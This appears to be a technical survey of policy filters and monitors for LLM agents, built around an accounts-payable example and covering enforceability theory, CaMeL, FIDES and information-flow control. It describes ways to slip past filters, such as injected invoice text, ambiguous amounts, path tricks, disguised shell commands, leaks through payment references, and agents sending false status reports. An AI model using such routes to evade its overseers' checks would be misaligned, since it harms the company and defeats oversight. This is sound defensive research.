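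Call a run σ. It is a sequence of steps, which may end or go on for ever. Let Π be the set of all runs that the system can produce, and let P be a policy, which is a test that Π passes or fails. If a monitor can enforce P, there must be a test p on single runs that meets three conditions:

1. P(Π) ⇔ for every σ in Π, p(σ). The policy judges each run by itself, because the monitor has no other runs to compare it with.
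2. If p(τ) fails for a finite run τ, then p(τσ) fails for every continuation σ. Nothing that happens later can excuse a violation. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't let a bad run continue in the hope that it will improve.
3. If p(σ) fails, then p(σ[..i]) fails for some number i, where σ[..i] is the first i steps of σ. Every violation shows up after finitely many steps, since otherwise the monitor would never have an occasion to act.

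A policy that meets these conditions is a safety property, a technical term from the study of programs meaning that no "bad thing" happens during any run. Schneider's theorem is that if a policy is not a safety property, no execution monitor can enforce exactly that policy. This also applies to a filter that refuses one tool call and lets the agent continue, because, as Schneider points out, notifying the program instead of stopping it does not add to the set of enforceable policies.

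Schneider draws monitors as automata. This one forbids sending a message after reading a file:

```
start --> [ no file read ] ---- FileRead ----> [ file read ]
            |        ^                           |       ^
            +--------+                           +-------+
          any step except                     any step except
             FileRead                              Send
```

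The monitor follows the arrows as the program runs and blocks any step for which the current state has no arrow. Here the only such step is Send after the program has read a file. Rule 4 is the same automaton, with "opens a bank file" in place of FileRead and "emails someone outside the company" in place of Send, and it needs one bit of memory.

The hard part is deciding what counts as Send. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways of sending a message, some well hidden, and that the definition must include them all. The accounts-payable agent's email tool is an obvious way, and its payment tool is a less obvious one. The supplier can read the reference on a payment, so the agent could put the company's bank balance there. Rule 4 doesn't cover payments, so it would let this through.

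When separate monitors are combined, an action goes ahead only if all of them allow it. Each monitor can only remove runs and cannot restore those another has removed, so the remaining runs satisfy every policy. The company can therefore write and check its rules one at a time. Sistla and colleagues used the proof checker Lean to prove related facts about their policy language, namely that adding a permissive rule never overrides a denial and that the order of the rules makes no difference.

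Default deny has to apply once, to the policy as a whole, so an action passes only if some rule allows it and no rule denies it. If the monitor for the €5,000 limit applied the default on its own, it would refuse every email, because it has no rule about email.

Kaptein and colleagues combine policies differently. Each policy returns a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability of a violation, and the system combines these as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…. Ten policies that each return 0.1 give a combined score of 0.65, which could block an action that no single policy would have blocked. They acknowledge this as an open problem, as well as the need to calibrate the scores against real violations, which nobody has done yet. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Plain conjunction is easier to defend for hard limits on payments.

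### Holding actions back

Schneider's monitors can only allow a step or stop it. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, study a stronger kind, the edit automaton, which can also suppress and insert steps. They require a monitor to be sound, meaning its output always complies with the policy, and transparent, meaning it leaves runs that already comply unchanged.

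Suppose the company wants every payment to be followed by an email notifying the supplier. This rule is not a safety property, because a payment without its email breaks the rule only until the email is sent. An edit automaton can still enforce it. The monitor reports to the agent that the payment has gone through but holds it back, and releases it along with the email only if the agent proposes that email.

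Edit automata can use this method to enforce what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties, with some technical exceptions. Under such a policy, an endless run is acceptable exactly when it keeps returning to an acceptable point, as a database does after each complete transaction. Renewal properties include every safety property and some others.

The method works only while the monitor can keep pretending that an action has happened. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that needs a reply to an email, which the monitor can't produce by pretending to send the email. Similarly, an agent that must quote the bank's transaction number in its message to the supplier can't do so until the bank has made the payment. Ray proves that a filter that must decide on each irreversible action immediately cannot enforce a rule of this kind. It can't reverse a payment it has allowed,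 and blocking one may spoil a run that would have complied with the rule. Allowing the filter to substitute a different action immediately doesn't let it enforce any more policies.

### Actions that a filter can only observe

Some safety properties can't be enforced. Schneider noticed that a monitor can't enforce a maximum waiting time in seconds, because it can't stop time from passing. Basin and colleagues later generalized this by distinguishing actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. Leaving aside some technical requirements, a policy is enforceable when every violation happens at a step the monitor can prevent.

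A monitor can enforce a rule that forbids logging in for three time units after a failure, because only a login would violate the rule and the monitor can refuse it. It cannot enforce a rule that requires a delivery within three time units of a request, because the violation occurs when the time runs out, and the monitor cannot stop time from passing.

The company could therefore enforce a rule against paying a supplier within 24 hours of a change to its bank details. The filter can't stop an employee from editing the register, but it can block the payment. The company could not use the filter to enforce a rule that the agent must pay every invoice within 30 days, because the agent would break that rule by letting the thirtieth day end without paying, which produces no output to block.

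### Four demands on the accounts-payable agent

A company that can't enforce a rule can often enforce a stricter one. Schneider observes that a monitor for a stricter policy also enforces the original, but refuses some acceptable runs. In the extreme case, the monitor refuses everything, so a stricter policy is useful only if the company can tolerate losing the acceptable runs it refuses.

The filter can enforce the payment cap and the daily total directly, without a stand-in. Each violation happens at an identifiable payment, which the filter can refuse, and the filter only has to store a running total and a date. Ray shows that a filter can also enforce a daily cap for each recipient if it has a clock the operator can trust.

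"Every valid invoice is eventually paid" is not a safety property. However long an invoice has been waiting, the agent might still pay it tomorrow, so the filter can never detect a violation. A filter could guarantee the rule only by keeping all invoices out. A partial substitute is to refuse all other payments while any approved invoice is more than 25 days old. That gives the agent some incentive to pay old invoices, but one disputed invoice would stop the company from paying anyone else, and an agent that did nothing would still comply. A reminder to a human clerk would probably work better.

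A filter can't enforce the rule "the email reveals nothing about the bank file" either, but for a different reason. Suppose the agent writes "we will pay today" when the company's balance is high and "we will pay on Thursday" when it is low. An agent that never looked at the balance could have written either sentence. The leak is the difference between what the agent writes in the two situations, so a monitor that checks only one run can't detect it. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor limited to single runs that never raises a false alarm detects none of these violations, whatever model or algorithm it uses.

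In a test with real models, a scheduling agent offered one free slot when a busy period was an ordinary meeting and a different slot when it was a confidential interview. Eight of the nine judges never objected when they checked the agent's steps one at a time. When shown both runs together, eight judges caught the leak in all 30 trials, and the ninth, Llama-4-Maverick, caught it in 17.

A company could deliberately compare runs, for example by giving the agent a false bank balance and checking whether its email changes. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) presents monitors that construct extra runs for comparison. But a language model's emails may differ by chance, so comparing them gives only statistical evidence.

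Rule 4 is the simpler answer. It stops the agent from sending outside email once it has opened a bank file, so no outside email can depend on what was in the file. The record that the agent opened the file must last as long as the agent's memory does. If the record resets at midnight but the agent keeps notes, an email sent on Tuesday can contain Monday's balance. The rule also blocks harmless emails, such as a reply to a supplier's question about a delivery.

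Finer stand-ins label data and track the labels from file to file, which blocks less. Sistla and colleagues' filter does this, treating anything a program writes after reading a file as if it came from that file. The filter blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs on two sets of programming tasks, counting only runs in which it could trace every action.

The last demand is that the agent's report to its manager be true. The filter can't enforce this, because its rules can refer only to amounts, accounts, suppliers and past actions, and no combination of these can define truth. Ray illustrates the general point with a rule against emailing personal data to unapproved recipients. Deciding whether a text contains personal data requires a judge that can be wrong, and the theorem about what a filter can enforce holds only relative to the facts supplied to the filter. The company could require the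 payment figures in the report to come straight from the payment log. Those figures would then match the log, but the agent would have to follow a template, and it could still leave out the invoice it forgot.

Hong and colleagues went through the requirements in three benchmarks for agents in areas such as airline bookings and medical records. They judged that fixed rules could enforce 74% of these requirements, and that 95% of those needed only simple checks, mostly on the values in a tool call. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) also relies on short Python tests of a tool call's arguments and the database.

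The 74% figure probably overstates what the method can do, because Hong and colleagues had to choose benchmarks whose rules were precise enough to check, and those all concern agents with a narrow job. Of the 80 security and safety benchmarks they reviewed, 85% contained no verifiable requirement. Many didn't specify what the agent must not do, and others included only instructions such as refusing "anything unsafe", without defining it.

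## How a filter turns a model's output into a decision

The function f(r, v, s) takes a canonical request, a policy version and a recorded state, but a model produces only text. Other software has to turn that text into a request, find the relevant facts, apply the rules and carry out the decision. An attacker can get around correct rules at any of these steps, for example by writing an amount that the filter and the bank read differently.

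### Where the check goes

The filter has to check each action before it takes effect. Checking only the agent's final answer is too late, because the agent calls tools before it answers. Sharma and Shah (2026) warn in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* that side effects may already have happened by then. The accounts-payable agent, for example, would have sent the money before the filter read its report.

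Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, a specification for systems that check agents' actions, compares four places for the check:

- **A gateway** is a separate server that passes tool calls on to the tools. The agent can't avoid it if the network offers no other route, but it misses anything that doesn't use the tool protocol, such as a shell command.
- **A library inside the agent's program** has access to the user's original request and the agent's memory. A bug or malicious code in the same program can call a tool without going through it.
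- **The operating system's kernel** is the hardest place to bypass. But it handles low-level operations such as opening a network connection, so it can't tell an email from a database query.
- **A hook in a vendor's service** is the only option for an agent that runs entirely on the vendor's computers. The customer has to trust the vendor to call the check before every action.

A gateway suits the accounts-payable agent, which has only four tools. If the gateway also holds the only password for the bank, an agent that finds another route to the bank still can't pay anyone. The software company Red Hat recommends a second, independent check inside the tool, in case an injected instruction gets past the first check or someone has misconfigured it.

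Errico divides the system by trust. The trusted parts are the checking system, the stored policy and the people who write it, the cryptographic keys and the underlying infrastructure. The untrusted parts are the model, the software that runs the agent, users' messages, documents, tool results and the agent's memory. Errico calls tools and human approvers "partially trusted" because the checking system can limit how an agent calls a tool but can't fix a bug in the tool or stop someone from deceiving an approver.

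That middle category is a little misleading, because any part whose failure can cause a forbidden effect belongs to the trusted base. The library option also fits badly with Errico's division, because it puts the trusted filter inside software that the specification treats as possibly compromised.

### From text to one exact request

The filter's parser turns the model's tool call into a typed request, a record with fixed fields that each hold one kind of value. A payment request might have a supplier, an account, an amount and a reference. The parser should reject a call with a missing field, an unknown field or an amount that isn't a number, and it should never fill in or correct values by guesswork.

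It is dangerous for the filter to guess what a call means, because the payment tool may guess differently. Suppose a call contains both "amount: 50" and "Amount: 5000". If the filter reads the first field and the tool reads the second, the filter approves a payment of 50 but the tool pays 5000. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tests changes to the capitalization of field names, among other tricks.

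The request also has to be complete. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires every value that matters to the decision to be fixed before the filter checks the request. "Pay the supplier's latest account" would fail, because the filter would approve the payment before the account was chosen.

The filter then canonicalises the output, converting each value to a single standard form, because the same value can be written in many ways. The text "€7.000" means seven thousand euros in Germany and seven euros in Britain. If the filter uses the British reading and the bank uses the German one, the filter will allow a €7,000 payment despite its €5,000 limit. It's safest to accept only one number format and store the amount as a whole number of cents.

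File paths cause similar trouble. The path "invoices/../bank/march.pdf" leads to a bank statement, because ".." means "go up one folder". A filter that checked only the first folder name would not record that the agent had opened a bank file, so Rule 4 would not take effect. The filter has to reduce the path to "bank/march.pdf" first. It also has to use the file system to resolve links, since a file in the invoice folder can be a link to one somewhere else.

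In other attacks, Aljumaily and colleagues hide a second recipient in an email's address field or put a trusted name before an @ sign in a web address, where browsers expect a user name. Their hardened checks stopped many more of these attacks than simple checks did.

Shell commands are the hardest to canonicalise, because the shell is a programming language. A command can store "rm", the name of the delete command, in a variable and then run the variable, so a search for the usual delete command finds nothing. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a filter that uses nine methods to rewrite disguised commands without running them. The filter checks the original and every rewritten version, then applies the strictest verdict. After Yang patched its rules, it gave the correct verdict on about 93% of disguised commands, so some disguises still worked. An operator who can replace the shell with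 a few narrow tools avoids most of this problem.

### Facts from trusted records

To apply Rule 1, the filter takes the supplier's number from the request and looks up the account in the company's register. The model may have written "new account, confirmed by phone" in the payment reference, but the filter ignores those words. Red Hat states the general principle that authorisation must not depend on how the model interprets a request. The same goes for the user's identity, which should come from the login system.

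Some decisions need documents as well as database entries. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a filter for company agents, with rules that can require particular types of evidence. A request to deploy new software might need an approved change ticket, test results and a plan for undoing the change. Each requirement needs an acceptable document of the right type, so ten weak documents can't replace a missing approval.

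The filter uses a statistical score to decide whether each document is acceptable. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues fitted the score to synthetic examples, using features such as the document's authority, its signature and whether it is current. The score is repeatable, but a forged document that scores just above the threshold still counts as evidence. The filter never wrongly allowed anything in 60,000 synthetic cases, but the correct answers in the test followed the same principles about evidence and review that the filter enforces, so the result is weaker than it sounds. If a ticket has a number, looking it up in the ticket system is safer than scoring a copy supplied by the agent.

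### The form of a rule

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for writing rules for agents. Rule 2 would look roughly like this:

```
rule @large_payment
trigger PaySupplier
check amount_over_5000
enforce stop
end
```

A rule's trigger is an event, usually an action that the agent is about to take. The check is a list of conditions, each a short program that returns true or false, and the rule applies only if all of them are true. The enforcement is the system's response, which can be to stop the agent, ask the user, run a prepared action or tell the model to reconsider.

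Wang and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. Their rule requires confirmation unless the recipient is a verified family member, so this transfer goes through, but a transfer to a new colleague also named Bob would need the user's confirmation. They also tested their rule language on an agent controlling a household robot. With the rules on, the agent carried out none of the hazardous instructions, and the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 59% to 54%.

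AgentSpec allows any action that no rule covers, because a rule applies only when its conditions hold. Wu and colleagues note that Cedar, a general language for access rules, refuses such actions by default. An operator who wants the strict design can get the same result in AgentSpec by adding a rule that runs before every action and stops any that is not on a list of permitted ones. The operator should also avoid the option that tells the model to reconsider, because it leaves the decision to the untrusted model.

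### When two rules disagree

Suppose a policy contains these two rules:

- **A:** Allow payments to the account on record.
- **B:** Deny payments above €5,000.

The agent proposes to pay €7,000 to the account on record, so both rules match. The decision now depends on how the filter combines them:

| Method | A comes first in the file | B comes first in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides: any denial wins | Deny | Deny |
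| First match: the earliest matching rule wins | Allow | Deny |
| Last match: the latest matching rule wins | Deny | Allow |
| Priorities: the highest number wins (A = 200, B = 100) | Allow | Allow |

If the filter applies the first or last matching rule, an employee who sorts the file alphabetically could release the €7,000 without changing either rule. Numeric priorities remove the dependence on order, but someone has to choose them. Errico's specification gives priority 1,000 to an example rule against deleting a database and 100 to one against emailing outsiders after reading personal data. If higher numbers take precedence, anyone who later writes an allow rule with priority 2,000 can override both, perhaps without having read them.

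Deny-overrides is the best choice for hard limits. VeriWeave uses a version with three outcomes. For a request x, let Q(x) be the set of rules that match it, and let d_q be the decision that rule q calls for. The filter's decision D(x) is:

- **deny**, if d_q = deny for at least one rule q in Q(x)
- **review**, if no matching rule denies, and either a matching rule calls for review, required evidence is missing or Q(x) is empty
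- **allow**, in every other case

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues state three propositions about this design. One is that removing evidence can never create a new "allow". The other two concern denials and repeated decisions.

**Deny dominance.** If some rule that matches x has the decision "deny", adding allow or review rules cannot make D(x) more permissive.

*Proof.* Let q be a matching rule with d_q = deny. After someone adds rules, the new set of matching rules Q′(x) contains everything in Q(x), so it still contains q. The condition for "deny" therefore still holds, and D(x) is still deny. The condition asks only whether such a rule exists, so the order of the rules makes no difference either. ∎

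The proposition protects only denials by rules that match. If the filter wrongly parses €7.000 as seven euros, Rule B doesn't match and has no effect. The proposition also doesn't cover requests that the filter holds back only because no rule applies to them, since one new allow rule can release them. It is still valuable within these limits. When Mohsenzadegan and colleagues switched off deny precedence, the share of synthetic cases that the filter wrongly allowed rose from zero to 21%.

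The filter has replay determinism, which means it returns the same decision, reasons and set of matching rules whenever the canonical request, policy version, method of scoring evidence, acceptance threshold and evaluation time are the same.

*Proof.* Whether a rule matches depends only on the request, the policy version and the time, so Q(x) is the same. Each document gets the same score and faces the same threshold, so the filter accepts the same evidence. D(x) depends only on Q(x) and the accepted evidence, and the reasons come from the same two things, so they are the same too. ∎

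The proof holds only if the weights in the evidence score stay fixed. If someone refits the score to new examples, an old request can get a different decision under the same rules, so the log has to record the versions of both the score and the policy.

### Running exactly what the filter checked

A correct decision is useless if the request changes before the tool runs it. The payment tool should therefore receive the canonical request, never the model's original text. Wu and colleagues go further and tie each decision to one exact action with an execution grant, a permission that the tool can use once. For a payment, it would work like this:

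1. The filter computes a fingerprint of the canonical request, a short code that changes if any field changes.
2. If the decision is "allow", the filter records the fingerprint, the policy versions, the evidence and the time. A separate step then issues a grant for that fingerprint.
3. Just before paying, the tool computes the fingerprint of the request it is about to run. If the fingerprints differ, or if the grant has expired or someone has revoked it, the tool refuses.
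4. The tool marks the grant as used and makes the payment in one indivisible step.

Without the single-use condition, a lost network message could lead the software to send the same €3,200 payment twice. Wu and colleagues tested their small reference program by making 32 simultaneous attempts to use one grant. They repeated the test 100 times, and exactly one attempt succeeded each time.

The daily limit has a similar timing problem. Suppose the company has paid €15,500 today and the agent proposes two payments of €4,000 at the same moment. Either one alone would bring the total to €19,500, so both pass if the filter checks both before adding either to the total, and the company ends up paying €23,500. The filter has to check the total and reserve the money in one step.

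*Matoi* (2026) places such checks in the service that receives the request. In its example, the service that pays refunds checks its own budget and the exact destination. The threats the paper considers include altered, duplicate and outdated requests. In the experiment, the receiver rejected the malformed and out-of-bounds requests, but it can't resist an attacker who has the service's signing key. Wu and colleagues stress that an execution grant doesn't guarantee that the tool will carry out the request faithfully or that the agent has no other route to the bank.

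### Logs and failures

For each decision, the log should record the request, the rule that decided it, the state, the policy version and the result. VeriWeave links its records so that auditors can detect tampering. If Rᵢ is the i-th record, its fingerprint is

hᵢ = SHA256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ Rᵢ)

where SHA256 is a standard fingerprint function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. Changing an old record changes its fingerprint and every later one. An attacker who controls the whole log could still recompute them all, so the company has to keep a recent fingerprint somewhere else or sign the records with a key the attacker doesn't have.

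If the filter itself fails, for example because it crashes or can't reach the supplier register, it should deny the request. Errico's specification prohibits any mode that lets actions through unchecked, although its description of the library option inconsistently allows for one. Yang's filter instead sends the request to a person, and has 13 automated tests for this behaviour. Referring requests to a person may suit a programmer who is already watching the agent, but it is riskier for payments, because an attacker who can crash the filter can choose which requests skip the rules and go straight to a manager.

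### Where a human approver fits

A person should decide only what the rules leave open. Suppose the company changes Rule 2 so that a manager can release payments between €5,000 and €10,000. Rule 1 should still apply to those payments, so the manager is never asked to approve €7,000 to an unknown account. VeriWeave does this by sending a request to a person only if no rule denies it.

The approval should also cover one exact request. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) distinguishes an approval that permits the next call to a tool, whatever it contains, from one that permits a single exact call. Under the first kind, a manager could approve a €7,000 payment to a supplier, and the agent could then propose a different payment that the approval would also cover. An approval that the system remembers for future requests is even broader and amounts to a new rule.

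Each request for approval gives an attacker another chance, as each try does against an unpredictable filter. Real managers probably get worse as the requests pile up. Aljumaily and colleagues simulate this with a reviewer whose chance of catching a harmful request is

h = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3L) × 0.93ᵏ

where L is the average number of legitimate requests per task and k is the number of earlier attempts and requests. With L = 0, the reviewer catches 90% of harmful requests at first, but only 44% after ten earlier ones.

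They then simulated a model that an attacker fully controls, with a human reviewer but no deterministic filter. With no limit on approval requests, the attacker achieved a severe action in every task. A limit of four requests per task reduced this to 73% of tasks, a limit of two to 37% and a limit of one to 17%. When the reviewer worked behind the strictest filter, no severe action succeeded, with or without a limit. They assumed how the reviewer would behave, so the percentages aren't predictions for a real office. The basic argument holds as long as the reviewer sometimes makes mistakes and the attacker can keep asking.

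The filter therefore has to enforce a fixed limit and refuse automatically once it is reached. For the accounts-payable agent, the company needs a daily limit as well as a limit per task, because an attacker can start more tasks by sending more invoices. An attacker could still use up the day's approvals with nonsense and delay genuine payments, but a delay usually costs the company less than a theft.

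Overly cautious rules also waste reviewers' attention. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues warn that staff who face too many reviews may start to approve them mechanically or bypass the filter. They asked two people to judge 150 invented cases based on EU and Austrian law. The two agreed on every case and would have allowed 80, but VeriWeave sent 30 of those to review. A language model, Gemma 4 31B, sent only one of the 80 to review and also allowed nothing that the two people would have stopped. It did better than VeriWeave on these cases, but they don't test how it would respond to an attacker who had studied it.

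### Text, actions and purposes

Many filters check only text. A schema checks that an output has the right fields, a blocklist searches for forbidden words, and a pattern can find strings formatted like card numbers. These checks are useful and take little compute, but they often can't detect what effect the text will have.

If a blocklist contains "DROP DATABASE", the command that deletes a whole database, a filter that checks all text would block an email in which the agent warns a colleague about the command. Errico's example rule avoids this mistake by looking for the phrase only in commands that the agent sends to the database tool. But the rule still wouldn't stop the agent from deleting the tables one at a time.

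Adding patterns helps only with some kinds of harm. Yang (2026), in a later paper also called *AgentTrust*, separates dangers that always involve a recognisable string, such as a command that erases the whole disk, from dangers that depend on intent. A command that retrieves a stored password looks the same whether an engineer needs it to fix a fault or a thief is stealing it. Yang wrote extra rules for cloud systems and tested them on new cases. Overall accuracy rose from 48% to 56%, but accuracy stayed at 29% for database actions, 50% for software packages and 59% for system monitoring, where verdicts often depended on intent.

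Determinism explains part of this result. If a harmful action and a harmless one have the same canonical request under the same policy and state, f(r, v, s) must return the same answer for both. Better patterns can't distinguish the two actions, because the filter's inputs are identical.

Rules can separate some of these cases, although Yang concludes that they can't separate any. Yang counts the destination of data among the things that depend on intent, but a filter can often check a destination. A payment to a thief and a payment to a supplier have the same form, so a pattern for account numbers can't tell them apart, but Rule 1 can by checking the register. Yang's argument holds when the destination is permitted and only the purpose is bad. Language models acting as judges scored about 84% on Yang's cases, so they can be a useful extra check, as long as they can't override a denial.

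A system's default rules also reflect what is easy to detect. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) tested AgentSpec with default rules that cover deleting files, sending data to websites and opening system files. The failures it studied were different, such as an agent rewriting its own goal or doing work nobody asked for, and an agent can do either using only permitted operations.

### Five decisions for the accounts-payable agent

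On a Tuesday morning, the company has already paid out €15,500. Its register lists Nordhof Paper as supplier 118, with an account ending in 4410, and Adler Logistics as supplier 205, with an account ending in 7302. The agent has opened "invoices/../bank/march.pdf", which the filter recorded as a bank file. The agent then proposes five actions, in this order:

| Proposed action | Canonical form | What decides it | Decision |
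|---|---|---|---|
| Pay "NORDHOF PAPER" EUR 3200.00, account ending "44 10" | Pay supplier 118, account 4410, 320,000 cents | Meets Rules 1, 2 and 3 | Allow |
| Pay Nordhof Paper €900, account ending 9907, reference "new account confirmed by phone" | Pay supplier 118, account 9907, 90,000 cents, same reference | Rule 1: the register has a different account | Deny |
| Pay Adler Logistics €4,100, account ending 7302 | Pay supplier 205, account 7302, 410,000 cents | Rule 3: the day's total would be €22,800 | Deny |
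| Email a payment date to billing@ourfirm.example.nordhof.example | Email to an address under nordhof.example, outside the company | Rule 4: the agent has opened a bank file | Deny |
| Email maria@OurFirm.example: "I have confirmed Nordhof's new account, 9907. Please update the register." | Email to maria@ourfirm.example, inside the company, same text | The policy permits internal email | Allow |

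The payment to Adler Logistics fails because the first payment raises the day's total to €18,700. The invoice may be genuine, and the agent can propose the payment again the next day. The email about the payment date is probably harmless too. Its address contains the company's name, but it belongs to the supplier, because whoever owns the name at the end of an internet address controls that address.

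The harmful action is the email to Maria. The agent hasn't confirmed anything, and account 9907 belongs to the thief who sent the invoice. Every field in the email is valid, the recipient is a colleague, and no rule checks whether the message is true. If Maria believes it and updates the register, Rule 1 will approve the next payment to the thief and refuse any payment to Nordhof's real account.

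Aljumaily and colleagues found the same kind of gap when they tested real models behind their strictest filter. The only successful attacks made the agent write a false status report, using a tool and a file the task permitted. The company could forbid the agent to email anyone who can edit the register, but the agent might then put the same sentence in its daily report. It would be more reliable for Maria to call Nordhof before she changes the account, using a number the company already had.

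## Filters that follow where data came from

The accounts-payable agent is allowed to open bank files and email suppliers. If it copies the company's balance from a bank file into an email, it discloses a secret through two permitted actions. It is also allowed to read invoices and make payments, but a thief who writes an invoice should not be able to choose which account receives the money. A filter that checks only the contents of each action can miss both problems. Rules 1 and 4 cover them for this agent, but Rule 4 also blocks harmless emails, and Rule 1 needs a register of every account the company might pay.

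Information-flow control is a finer method that labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may receive it. A filter checks these labels before each action. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that permissions control only whether an agent can reach some data, not what it may then do with it. The paper finds an information-flow failure in all eleven real attacks it analyses.

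### How labels spread

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two kinds of label. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data, and an integrity label lists who could have written it. When a program combines x and y, the result gets these labels:

- readers(xy) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)
- writers(xy) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

Suppose Maria and the treasurer may read the bank file, while Maria and Nordhof Paper may read a delivery schedule that Nordhof wrote. If a note draws on both, only Maria may read it, and Nordhof counts as one of its possible writers. Many systems need only two labels for who may read data, secret or public, and two for who may have written it, trusted or untrusted. One untrusted input then makes the whole result untrusted. Engineers call such data tainted, and they call keeping track of it taint tracking.

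Two policies follow from tracking where data came from. An action with serious consequences must rest entirely on trusted data, and, for confidentiality, everyone who can receive a message must be allowed to read its contents. The confidentiality policy can also cover the reference field on a payment, which Rule 4 leaves open.

Data is harder to trace through a language model than through ordinary code. An engineer can trace which inputs affect a sum, but any word of a model's output might depend on any word the model has read. Costa and colleagues therefore give the output the combined label of the whole conversation, so once the agent has read one untrusted invoice, everything it proposes afterward is also labeled untrusted.

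Label checks reduced the share of tasks an agent completed on the benchmark from *AgentDojo* (2024), which has 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts, and 629 security tests with planted instructions. Costa and colleagues report that an ordinary agent running GPT-4o completed 98.8% of the banking tasks without label checks and 37.5% with them. On the Slack tasks, completion fell from 93.3% to 20.0%.

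Some newer systems try to label data more precisely. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes NeuroTaint, which tracks taint through both the model and ordinary code, and Agent-Sentry, which checks whether untrusted sources influenced the sensitive values in a tool call. If such a system misses an influence, it treats an attacker's instruction as trusted.

### CaMeL: plan first, read later

Another answer is to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. The programmer Simon Willison proposed this in 2023 as the dual-LLM pattern. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), turns the pattern into a working system:

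1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a short Python program.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores each tool's result in a variable. The planning model never reads these results.
3. When the program needs to make sense of a document, it calls a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter records the sources and permitted readers of every value.
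5. Before each tool call, a policy checks those records and allows or refuses the call.

For the request "Pay the latest invoice", the program might be:

```
invoice = read_invoice("latest")
account = quarantined("Which account should we pay?", invoice)
amount  = quarantined("What is the total?", invoice)
pay(account, amount)
```

White text in the invoice can't make this program email the bank file, because none of its code sends email. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this control-flow integrity, meaning that only trusted information determines which sequences of tool calls are possible. They consider a system secure in CaMeL's sense if it has this property and enforces its policy on every tool call.

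Aljumaily and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system. "Provable" overstates the result, because CaMeL has no theorem showing that its label tracking is sound, as Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) note in *The LLMbda Calculus*. They add that the CaMeL paper calls formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work.

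In later runs, CaMeL also reduced task completion by more than seven percentage points. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on the full benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's rival system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59 and let 4 attacks through. Garby and colleagues reran the banking tasks with two models. Turning on CaMeL's policies reduced task completion from 66.7% to 37.5% with GPT-5.2 and from 70.8% to 37.5% with MiMo-v2.5. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished.

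The perfect security scores are also weaker evidence than they seem. *AgentDojo* describes its attacks as relatively simple. Garby and colleagues examined 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack, and found that in 97 the attack needs a step that would never appear in a plan for the task. Those attacks fail because of the plan, regardless of the labels. The newest models also resist the benchmark's attacks without added defences. In a multi-agent version, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 withstood all 949 attacks undefended. They warn that this does not show immunity, since attackers in a large public competition got past every frontier model.

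### FIDES: hide what would taint the conversation

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the usual loop in which a model, the planner, proposes one tool call at a time. When a tool returns data that would taint the conversation, FIDES stores the data in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass that name to another tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about the contents. It can also open the variable, but the conversation then takes on the variable's label, and the policy blocks many later actions.

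The one deliberate exception is that a policy may let the planner act on an answer that came from untrusted text if the quarantined model can answer only yes or no. An attacker can falsify the answer but can't fit a new instruction into one bit.

The formal guarantee for secrets, explicit secrecy, covers only direct flows of data. Someone who can observe which tools the agent calls may still infer something. In the tests, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary GPT-4o agent, 21 against FIDES with its policies off, and none with them on. These counts leave out cases that Costa and colleagues judged AgentDojo to have scored wrongly or that their policies deliberately allow. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

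| Setting | GPT-4o, undefended | GPT-4o, FIDES with policies | o1, undefended | o1, FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 59.0 | 70.0 | 64.5 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 41.0 | 82.0 | 68.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 52.5 | 96.2 | 56.2 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 47.6 | 87.6 | 54.3 |

The stronger model, o1, closes much of the gap in office and travel tasks but little of it in banking, where many tasks involve reading a file and following the instructions in it.

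The zero in the security results depends on favourable labels. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, but a real operator doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. The version they tested also lacked the restriction to yes-or-no answers, so these results don't show how well that exception works.

FIDES can also use many tokens. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL and FIDES to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The CaMeL version added 1.88 times the tokens of an undefended agent. The FIDES version added 29.6 times, because it sends the whole history back to the planner at every step.

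### The account number in the invoice

In the four-line program above, white text can still fool the quarantined model into returning the thief's account number. CaMeL's interpreter records that the number came from the invoice, so a policy that requires a trusted account number will refuse the payment. The policy will also refuse payment to every honest supplier whose account number comes from an invoice.

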